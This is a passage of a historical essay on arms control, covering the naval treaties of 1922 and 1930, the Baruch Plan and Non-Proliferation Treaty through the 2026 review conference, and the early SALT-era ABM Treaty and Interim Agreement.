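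Michael Krepon reports in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the United States in the end gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. These totals combine old and new ships. In Hughes's original offer, unfinished ships made up nearly three-quarters of the American tonnage, while old ships, some already scrapped, made up about 70 per cent of the British tonnage. The United States therefore gave up more future strength than the totals suggest, provided Congress would have paid to finish the ships.

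The promise on bases was a real concession in the western Pacific. Krepon quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who thought the treaty made both countries' home territories safe and gave Japan control of East Asian waters. After the Second World War, the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the naval treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. But John H. Maurer notes that neither Washington nor London wanted to pay for strong bases there. The United States therefore probably gave up a right it would have been slow to use.

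The U.S. Naval Institute reports a more recent view that the limits made American officers more inventive. Without bases along the way, they had to work out how to fight across the Pacific, and they redesigned their carriers and submarines to do it. The treaty also let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battle cruisers into carriers. If this view is right, the restriction prepared the United States for the war it eventually fought, though nobody in 1922 could have counted on that.

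The end of the alliance between Britain and Japan helped the United States, whichever baseline is used. The two had been allies for twenty years, and Americans suspected them of working together. At the treaty ceilings, their capital ships totaled 840,000 tons, against America's 525,000. Britain and Japan replaced the alliance with a looser agreement that also included the United States and France. A war against both had never been likely, but American planners now had less reason to prepare for one.

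### What Britain gained and lost

Britain's result was almost the reverse. If the United States would have finished its programme, Britain gained a great deal, because the treaty kept it equal with a rival that was about to pull well ahead. If Congress would have stopped funding the programme, Britain gave up a lead that it could have kept fairly cheaply.

Britain could not easily have afforded a naval race. Maurer and Maurer report that the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and the government owed the United States a huge war debt. In 1919 Admiral John Jellicoe had recommended at least 12 new capital ships to keep level with the United States, and a separate Pacific fleet of 16 that would cost about £14 million a year to run. Lloyd George's government wanted to cut spending, and accepted Hughes's scheme over the Admiralty's objections.

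Beatty complained that the halt in building would keep Britain from applying the lessons of the war to its battleships, and that idle shipyards would no longer be able to build them by the time it ended. The two new ships that Britain was allowed in exchange for the *Mutsu* partly answered the first complaint. The second was more serious, although Britain kept its yards partly occupied by building other kinds of ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the years after the treaty as the United States and Japan combined.

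The loss of the Japanese alliance hurt Britain more than it helped anyone else. Britain had relied on Japan to keep the peace in the Pacific, and now had to plan for a war against Japan there, using a base at Singapore and a fleet sent from Europe. The historian Correlli Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history", and argued that Britain should have renewed the alliance and built more ships. John H. Maurer doubts that this would have made the empire safer. That policy would have required the spending that the government was trying to avoid, and might have persuaded Congress to finish the American fleet. Barnett's plan looks best if Congress would still have refused to fund that fleet.

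### Cruisers and the London treaties

Hughes also proposed limits on smaller ships. His proposal allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each and Japan 270,000, with similar limits for submarines. The powers could not agree on these limits. France refused limits on its smaller ships after accepting a small battleship fleet, and Britain wanted more cruisers than any other power to protect its trade and colonies.

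The competition moved to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray, 1974) quotes Hedley Bull's finding that within two years all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum permitted size. Japan did especially well. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who judged Japan's heavy cruisers faster, longer-ranged and more heavily gunned than American ones, and wrote that the Japanese navy meant them as substitutes for battleships. The treaty therefore held Japan back less than the 60 per cent ratio suggests. Without the treaty, Japan would probably still have built some of these cruisers, but it would have had less reason to use them in place of battleships.

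Governments also argued about the rules themselves. The treaty let them improve the protection of old battleships within limits. The United States and Japan did so extensively, and British officials complained that the Americans had broken the rules. By the early 1930s many American officers thought their battleships were better than Britain's, even though the treaty set the same ceiling for both countries.

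A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, mainly because the British and Americans could not agree on how many each should have. When the naval powers tried again in London in 1930, Japan again wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Under a compromise, it received 69.75 per cent in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed not to complete the last of its heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72.2 per cent of American strength in that class in 1935 before its share fell. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan if it refused. The parties also put off new battleships until the end of 1936 under Article 1 of the treaty, reprinted in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

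Japan's Prime Minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted the terms over the objections of his naval staff, with help from the Emperor. An assassin shot him six weeks after he won final approval for the treaty, and he died of the wound months later. Kato Kanji and his allies then drove the officers who had supported the treaties out of influential posts. The two treaties had held Japan to an inferior position, and resentment of this helped the officers who wanted to end the limits. The treaties were only one of several causes of these officers' rise, since the invasion of Manchuria and the Depression also strengthened them.

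### Japan's withdrawal and American rearmament

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference when the other two refused. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. Japan then built the Yamato class, the largest battleships in the world, and in 1937 and 1938 it began two 25,000-ton aircraft carriers. This shipbuilding suggests that the limits had been restraining Japan, at least by the 1930s, but it is weaker evidence about 1922, when Japan had a more cautious government and less money to spend.

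Japan's leaders had also changed their estimate of the United States. Kato Tomosaburo had thought Japan could not win a naval race against American industry. According to Maurer and Maurer, his successors argued that industry would not matter if American politicians lacked the will to use it. For several years they seemed to be right. Congress approved more than a hundred ships in 1934, but spread them over eight years. Krepon writes that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach the strength the treaties permitted until 1942.

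The United States ordered a far larger fleet at the end of the 1930s, after wars had begun in Asia and Europe. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper from September 1941 warning that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked in December, while it still had the advantage.

Critics such as Costlow hold the treaties partly responsible for this delay. In his view, Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish, and officials feared that building up to the limits would start an arms race. Stimson, who later ran the War Department, disagreed. He wrote that Congress and the President, with public support, had prevented the building of warships after 1930, and that the London treaty had not.

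The dispute is hard to settle because, like the verdict on 1922, it depends on whether Congress would have paid for a naval race in the 1920s. If so, the treaty deprived the United States of hundreds of thousands of tons of capital ships and may have led it to neglect its navy, and Britain and Japan were the main winners. If not, the treaty cannot have caused much of the later weakness, and it limited Japan's battleships for about 14 years while the United States gave up little. Congress's behaviour after 1922 cannot settle the question alone, since the treaty may have influenced it. But Borah's campaign began before the treaty, and Congress was still slow to build after Japan had given notice of withdrawal. On balance this favours the view that Congress would not have paid for a race, although it might still have finished some of the ships that were nearly complete.

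## Limiting who has nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, whereas in 1922 it had bargained with rivals that already had battleships. It had only about nine bombs when it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all atomic technology under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two countries sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let both of them keep their nuclear weapons and asked nearly all other countries not to acquire any.

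### The plan of 1946

The American offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, shaped much of the panel's thinking. The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

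The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. Many of the plants that serve a civilian nuclear industry can also make the explosive material for a bomb. If every state ran its own plants and promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to guess how each state meant to use the material. The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. States could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any dangerous plant that the agency did not run would then be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to use it for.

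To guard against breakout, the agency would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain little over neighbours that could do the same, and the seizure would warn other countries before the first bomb was ready.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with many friends in the Senate, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the agency but added "condign" punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also weakened the provision for international ownership of mines. Acheson thought the punishment clause was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war whether or not a treaty provided for it. In his view, the clause added no security and gave Moscow a reason to refuse.

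Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. The table only outlines the order of steps, since he left the exact timing to the treaty.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| The states sign a treaty | Keeps its bombs and may make more | Gives up its veto over punishment |
| The agency surveys the world's uranium | Opens its deposits | Opens its deposits, and with them much of a closed country |
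| The agency takes over mines and plants | Hands over its plants in stages | Hands over its plants and stops its bomb programme |
| Control works | Stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares what it knows | Receives the remaining information |

If the process had broken down between the second step and the last, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned a good deal about Soviet mines and factories. The Soviet Union would have lost years of work on its own bomb. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

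Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then pass national laws against making them. International control could come later. Only the United States had any atomic weapons, and it would have had to destroy them before it could check what other countries were building. In December 1946 the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but not international ownership. American officials thought the inspections would miss secret plants.

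### Why safe terms for the leader failed

Each government had proposed the order that was safest for itself. A compromise in small matching steps was hard to design because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, a ban needs closer monitoring than a generous limit.

The Soviet Union also had an attractive alternative to a treaty. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and could expect to match the United States in time if he rejected the plan. Accepting it would have required him to trust the United States to complete the last step, and would have gained him only an equality that he expected to reach alone. For these reasons, even more generous American terms might have failed.

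Americans disagreed about how long their lead would last without an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated three or four years for any technically advanced country. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to offer much for an early agreement. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech.

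In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people face a technology that could destroy them. But that support may be weak and cynical. An official who expected Moscow to refuse could back the Baruch Plan without giving anything up and let the Soviet Union take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that secrecy probably did harm, that the public could push governments towards cooperation but was poorly informed, and that policymakers improvised more than they followed a grand strategy. Because the study covers a single episode, it is better evidence of how such an offer can fail than of how often it would.

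In this case the United States probably did give up something by insisting on safe terms. A working agency would have ended the American monopoly, a relative loss in the short run, but the United States would never have faced thousands of Soviet warheads, an enormous absolute gain. It is doubtful that such an agency was ever achievable.

### From the test ban to the treaty of 1968

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 constrained the countries that led the negotiations less than it seemed to. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, where they carried out most of their Cold War tests. France, the newest nuclear power, and China, which had no bomb yet, refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. The treaty hindered signatories without nuclear weapons more,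 but they could still test underground. India, which had signed, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in 1974 without breaking the treaty.

Governments had meanwhile begun to discuss a treaty limiting which countries could possess nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China's first test, in October 1964, made the danger seem more immediate. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons, and it objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several member countries. The United States dropped the fleet but kept a separate arrangement that placed American nuclear weapons on allied soil under American control. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

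The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May not pass them on or help others to make them | May not make or acquire them |
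| Inspection | No duty to accept it | International inspectors check all their nuclear material |
| Peaceful technology | Promise to share it | Have a right to it |
| Disarmament | Promise to negotiate in good faith | Make the same promise |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors compare a state's declared stocks of uranium and plutonium with what they measure, and the agency can report a violator to the Security Council.

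The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the problem the Baruch Plan had faced in 1946 by allowing both the United States and its main rival, the Soviet Union, to keep their nuclear weapons. Neither country had to disarm first or let inspectors near its warheads. They still had to persuade more than a hundred other governments to accept a permanent disadvantage.

The usual explanation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews new archival work that casts doubt on this explanation. Gheorghe singles out Dane Swango's finding that the clause on peaceful technology was hardly a concession, because the United States continued the nuclear assistance it was already giving when that suited its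 wider interests. The disarmament promise was also a small concession at first. After the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, a Chinese vice-premier told his Romanian counterpart that he saw little chance of the superpowers keeping it. He cited the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, for the view that treaties were pieces of paper that one could tear up.

### Collusion between rivals

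*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which Coe and Vaynman wrote before their work on inspection, offers a different explanation. It argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep others from getting the bomb. Each could press its own allies to give it up, but doing so was burdensome and strained the alliance. Each also had reason to fear that the other would take advantage. If Washington restrained West Germany while Moscow let a client arm, the United States would have used its influence to weaken its own side. By acting together, the two could share the burden of enforcement and guard against such exploitation.

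Even two superpowers could not coerce the whole world, so most states had to comply willingly. The historian Hal Brands writes in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) that Coe and Vaynman consider expectations crucial. A government will more readily go without the bomb if it believes that the great powers will also stop its neighbours from getting it. Enforcement against a few states can therefore lead many others to comply.

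Coe and Vaynman tested this against historical evidence, mainly recent scholarship and a modest number of archival documents. They traced the superpowers' collusion to two quarrels, between France and the rest of NATO and between China and the Soviet Union, from which the superpowers had learned how much trouble an ally with its own bomb could make. They also disputed the claim that the regime was ineffective, noting that few countries acquired nuclear weapons after it began.

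Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the same forum, gave more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the growing ability of each superpower to destroy the other, which pushed both to accept the existing order in Europe. If Nuti is right, two rivals may collude only once they are roughly equal and have settled some of their larger disputes. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the rivals only need to fear what their own friends would do with the weapon. Both accounts fit the 1960s, so this case alone cannot show which is right.

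The collusion was also incomplete. Nuti notes that both governments put the Cold War first when it clashed with non-proliferation. American officials also used other tools with their allies. Gheorghe describes work by John Krige on how the United States used its bilateral ties with Britain to limit competition in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Gheorghe also describes work by William Burr on how Kissinger brought France, which had not signed the treaty, into a club of nuclear exporters.

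### Threats and bribes

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) explains why the leading states needed more than a treaty. Offering every country the same terms avoids many separate negotiations, but the terms must satisfy the most reluctant country the leading states want to include, so the others get more than they needed to join. Separate deals give each country only what it needs, but they take far more work. Verdier's solution is to combine the two and leave some countries out.

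His model treats the nuclear powers as one player and the other states as pairs of local rivals. Each rival would like to have the bomb while its neighbour does not. Let z stand for the intensity of the rivalry and c for the cost of building weapons. The nuclear powers offer a reward a for joining and threaten a penalty d for staying out. A state joins and complies if

a + d ≥ z − c

The right-hand side is what the state would gain by arming while its neighbour did not. The condition is the same if the neighbour stays outside the treaty, because arming then keeps the state from being the only one without the bomb.

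Suppose c is 2 and the treaty by itself provides a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. Suppose also that the nuclear powers would give at most 8 in extra rewards to disarm any one state.

| Local rivalry | z | Reward and penalty needed | Treaty provides | Extra needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Joins on the treaty's terms |
| Serious | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Joins with a separate deal |
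| Bitter | 14 | 12 | 2 | 10 | Stays out and pays the penalty |

Members may also cheat. In Verdier's model, a member that cheats keeps the reward if it isn't caught and suffers a punishment s if it is. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a member stays honest only if a + s is at least twice z − c. The state with the serious rivalry gets a total reward of 3, so it must face a punishment of at least 5 if caught. If inspectors caught four cheats in five, a punishment of 2 would be enough. Good inspection therefore reduces the leader's cost of making threats.

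Real countries fit the three groups fairly well. Countries such as Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified early and would probably have settled for less than the treaty gave them. Sweden had a weapons programme, but its prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that its decision on whether to build a bomb depended on whether West Germany got one. NATO members already had American protection. South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, but the United States stopped the sale by threatening to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor and by promising to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

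Verdier then compared these predictions with actual membership and found that a country's decision to join was statistically related to the burden of complying and the bilateral incentives it received. His model assumes that the superpowers act as one and that everyone knows how badly each state wants nuclear weapons. Neither assumption is quite true. The second matters more for a leading state deciding how much to offer, because a government that exaggerates its interest in weapons may get a better deal.

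### Whether the treaty changed anyone's mind

Few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have built nuclear weapons, but this does not prove that membership stopped the rest. States with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to join, because they give up nothing by joining.

Comparing treaty members with non-members can be misleading, because states that do not want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join. Imagined as a world of 100 states, the problem looks like this. Eighty states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all of them join. Of the 20 interested states, ten join and ten stay out, and five in each group start a weapons programme. About 6 per cent of the 90 members then seek the bomb, compared with 50 per cent of the ten non-members, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

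Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how inclined each government was to commit to such a treaty and adjusted for it when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical support for the view that the treaty had an effect of its own, but it depends on how well the researchers could measure an inclination that governments often hide. A state may also ratify because it has just abandoned the bomb, in which case membership did not cause the decision. South Africa, for example, joined in 1991 after dismantling six finished weapons.

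Nicholas Miller studied American enforcement in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions on would-be nuclear states much more likely. Miller found that from then on, sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but the threat of them deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. He used statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

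This pattern makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Governments that need American trade and protection see the danger and never start a weapons program. Those that go ahead are isolated and have little to lose, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposes tend to fail. Other changes at about the same time could also explain the finding, such as suppliers tightening their export rules and more states joining the treaty. Miller partly addresses this by comparing states that depended on the United States to different degrees, since a general change should not have affected dependent states more than others. But the dependent states also had American protection and less need of a bomb.

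His result also makes it harder to judge how much credit the treaty deserves, because part of the apparent effect of membership may come from fear of the United States. The two probably worked together, since the treaty gave Washington a rule to enforce that most governments had accepted, and inspectors to report violations. Gavin and colleagues note that Roland Popp, who co-edited the archival research, thinks the treaty mattered but had only a limited effect at first.

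### The American account

Nuclear weapons narrow the gap between strong and weak states, which threatened the United States more than most countries because its conventional forces could reach almost anywhere. The treaty improved its position relative to every country except the Soviet Union, which kept its own weapons and shared the benefit. In January 2025, nine countries had 12,241 warheads, and Russia and the United States held 90 per cent of them, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026).

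Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 Kennedy warned of. His figure is a poor baseline for judging the treaty's effect, though, because he was arguing for a test ban and had reason to make the future sound alarming. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had other reasons not to, such as their allies, poor finances or hostile voters. A fair guess is that without the treaty and the American pressure behind it, there would have been several more nuclear states, but not 15 more.

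The United States also took on burdens. It promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Gavin points out that these promises required it to have more nuclear forces. Only part of this burden resulted from non-proliferation, because the United States would have defended West Germany and Japan against the Soviet Union even without the regime. The added burden consists of the forces it kept abroad, or the risks it accepted, to stop an ally from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Korea is a clear example.

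When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited some of its nuclear weapons. Verdier credits American mediation and money with bringing all three into the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia also gave Ukraine assurances about its borders. Russia's later invasions of Ukraine have made it harder to persuade other countries to rely on such assurances.

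The United States sometimes put other goals ahead of non-proliferation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help. Brands quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown as saying of the Pakistani nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan developed nuclear weapons anyway, American officials pressed them not to test or announce them. Brands counts this as a partial success, since open arsenals would probably have alarmed neighbours more.

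Members cheated as well. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the IAEA sought wider powers of access, but states could choose whether to grant them. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In 1994 it agreed to pause its programme in return for an American promise of fuel oil and two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given more than ten years' warning, but the United States had no response it was willing to use, since war could have destroyed Seoul and North Korea was too isolated for sanctions to put enough pressure on it.

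On balance, the United States gained from the non-proliferation regime, both in absolute terms and relative to the states that stayed non-nuclear. The regime did less harm to American interests than it first appears. But the United States relied on unusual help from the Soviet Union, its main rival, and on power that the treaty did not create.

### The extension of 1995

The treaty had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its parties had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Many non-nuclear states preferred fixed periods because they could then demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. The United States wanted an indefinite extension to avoid giving them that leverage.

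American envoys spent more than a year lobbying governments one by one, as one would expect from Verdier's model. In April the five nuclear powers renewed their assurances to states without the bomb. At the conference in New York, Canada collected more than a hundred signatures for indefinite extension, enough for a majority. Opponents could still have made the vote bitter, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, put together a package that everyone could accept without a vote. It included stronger reviews every five years and a set of disarmament principles, which called for a treaty by 1996 to ban all nuclear tests. Arab states, which objected to Israel's weapons, got a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

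Washington had exchanged political promises for a permanent legal rule. The non-nuclear states lost the power to let the treaty lapse, and the promises gave them no equivalent power. President Bill Clinton signed the test ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The resolution on the Middle East proved more awkward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposal for a conference on the Middle East weapons-free zone.

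### After the 2026 Review Conference

The treaty now has 191 parties, but its last three review conferences ended without an agreed document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three in a row had never failed before. The 2022 conference broke down when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and the next one ended in New York on 22 May 2026.

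The immediate dispute concerned Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in June 2025 and again from February 2026. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites was no longer in the draft. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them.

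The quarrel over Iran can hide the older one over disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. The record in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows how much the negotiators cut from the first draft:

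- criticism of states that were modernising or enlarging their arsenals
- a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, which expired in February 2026
- a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first
- the statement that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even while accusing one another of building up weapons and, in one case, of secret testing. But most other states defeated an American attempt to remove support for the test ban. Still, the common interest that Coe and Vaynman described has outlasted the Cold War, at least in that the nuclear powers agree on keeping their own freedom of action.

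They agree less about enforcement. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the council. The agency estimates that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but the United States has also lost much of the information that the treaty used to provide, because of the dispute over access.

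Iran remains a party to the treaty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that the foreign ministry promised in October to meet Iran's obligations for as long as it stays in. The ministry was also considering a Russian offer to take Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that, according to the head of parliament's security committee, parliament could pass an exit law quickly if the leadership decided to leave. It adds that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. Moscow thus shields Iran from punishment but still prefers that it not have a bomb.

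Neither the failed conference nor the Iranian debate has changed anyone's legal duties. The parties will not hold another review until 2031, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds them still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* argues that the treaty loses authority because the pressure falls on Iran, North Korea and states that might keep open the option of building a bomb, such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia, while the nuclear powers modernise their arsenals. Resentment alone has not yet driven many governments out of the treaty. A successful Iranian exit could do more damage, because some states gave up the bomb believing that someone would stop their rivals from getting it, and they would have to reconsider.

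## Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, 1972 to 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals. The two governments began negotiating limits in November 1969 at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and agreements restricted their long-range nuclear weapons for most of the time until February 2026. The United States generally led in technology but not always in numbers. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, while American missiles were more accurate and had begun to carry several warheads each, so whether a treaty helped the United States depended a good deal on what it counted.

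### Multiple warheads, interceptors and counterforce

Most long-range missiles in the 1960s carried one warhead. American engineers then learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is a network of radars and interceptors, which are defensive missiles designed to destroy incoming warheads.

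Both inventions matter because of counterforce, the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it 80 per cent of the time. If every missile carries one warhead, attacking is foolish, because an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 80 missiles and has none left to face the other 20. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads at each silo. Each silo then has a 4 per cent chance of surviving, so the victim keeps about four missiles with 40 warheads, while the attacker keeps 80 missiles with 800.

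In the second situation, each government knows during a crisis that whoever fires first will gain a large advantage. Interceptors increase the temptation to strike first, since a defence that could never stop 1,000 warheads might stop most of the 40 left after a first strike. Submarines reduce it, because an attacker cannot find the missiles they carry. For these reasons, Schelling and Halperin recommended in 1961 that arms control limit accurate first-strike weapons and missile defences, and encourage weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate.

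### The ABM Treaty

Laird and Packard, who ran the Defense Department under Nixon, came to favour a strict treaty only because they doubted Congress would pay for more than two interceptor sites. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they expected American interceptors to be far better than Soviet ones because of American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing.

In 1971 the Defense Department began to insist on four American missile defense sites for every Soviet one, because Laird and Packard believed that Congress would eventually fund four. The two delegations argued about this for most of a year. The Americans lowered their demand to two for one, while the Soviets held to the equal numbers that Washington had proposed in April 1970. Laird and Packard had meanwhile come to favor another design, with several short-range interceptors beside each missile silo.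 Under this plan, the United States would have had thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, and the Soviet Union only its one site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality.

The treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of 1974 reduced this to one site. The Defense Department had lost on numbers, but it won several clauses that it cared about:

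- Each side could go on testing interceptors at agreed ranges. To separate legal tests from illegal ones, the negotiators had to write detailed technical definitions, for example of how powerful a radar could be.
- Neither side could test or deploy more exotic defences, but research that stopped short of testing remained legal.
- The clause on withdrawal for "supreme interests" stayed in, although the Soviet delegates thought it unnecessary, as did the American officials who wanted a permanent ban.

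Officials who wanted an advantage expected to leave the treaty once American interceptors were ready and Congress was more generous.

Congress soon gave good evidence of what the United States would have built without the treaty. The Army's only missile defence site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975, and within days the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. It is harder to tell what the Soviet Union would have built. In *Negotiating Primacy*, the historian James Cameron (2025) reports that a Soviet scientific committee had decided by October 1967 that a national missile defence was not feasible, and stopped the project to build one. After the first round of SALT, Moscow again saw no prospect of a large defence that worked, and preferred an agreement that would constrain the Americans too.

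If the Soviet leaders kept to that view, the treaty prevented far fewer Soviet interceptors than Laird and Packard feared Moscow would build. It was still useful to Washington as insurance against a Soviet change of mind. The United States gave up little in return, since Congress would not have paid for many American interceptors anyway and the treaty allowed the research that mattered most to the American lead.

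### The Interim Agreement

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles that day. It froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. The text gave figures only for submarines, so the land figures are the usual American counts.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land, 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
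| On submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| On submarines, upper limit | 710 | 950 |

Either side could reach the higher submarine limit only by retiring older launchers, so the totals could not grow. The Soviet Union was therefore allowed about 38 per cent more launchers than the United States.

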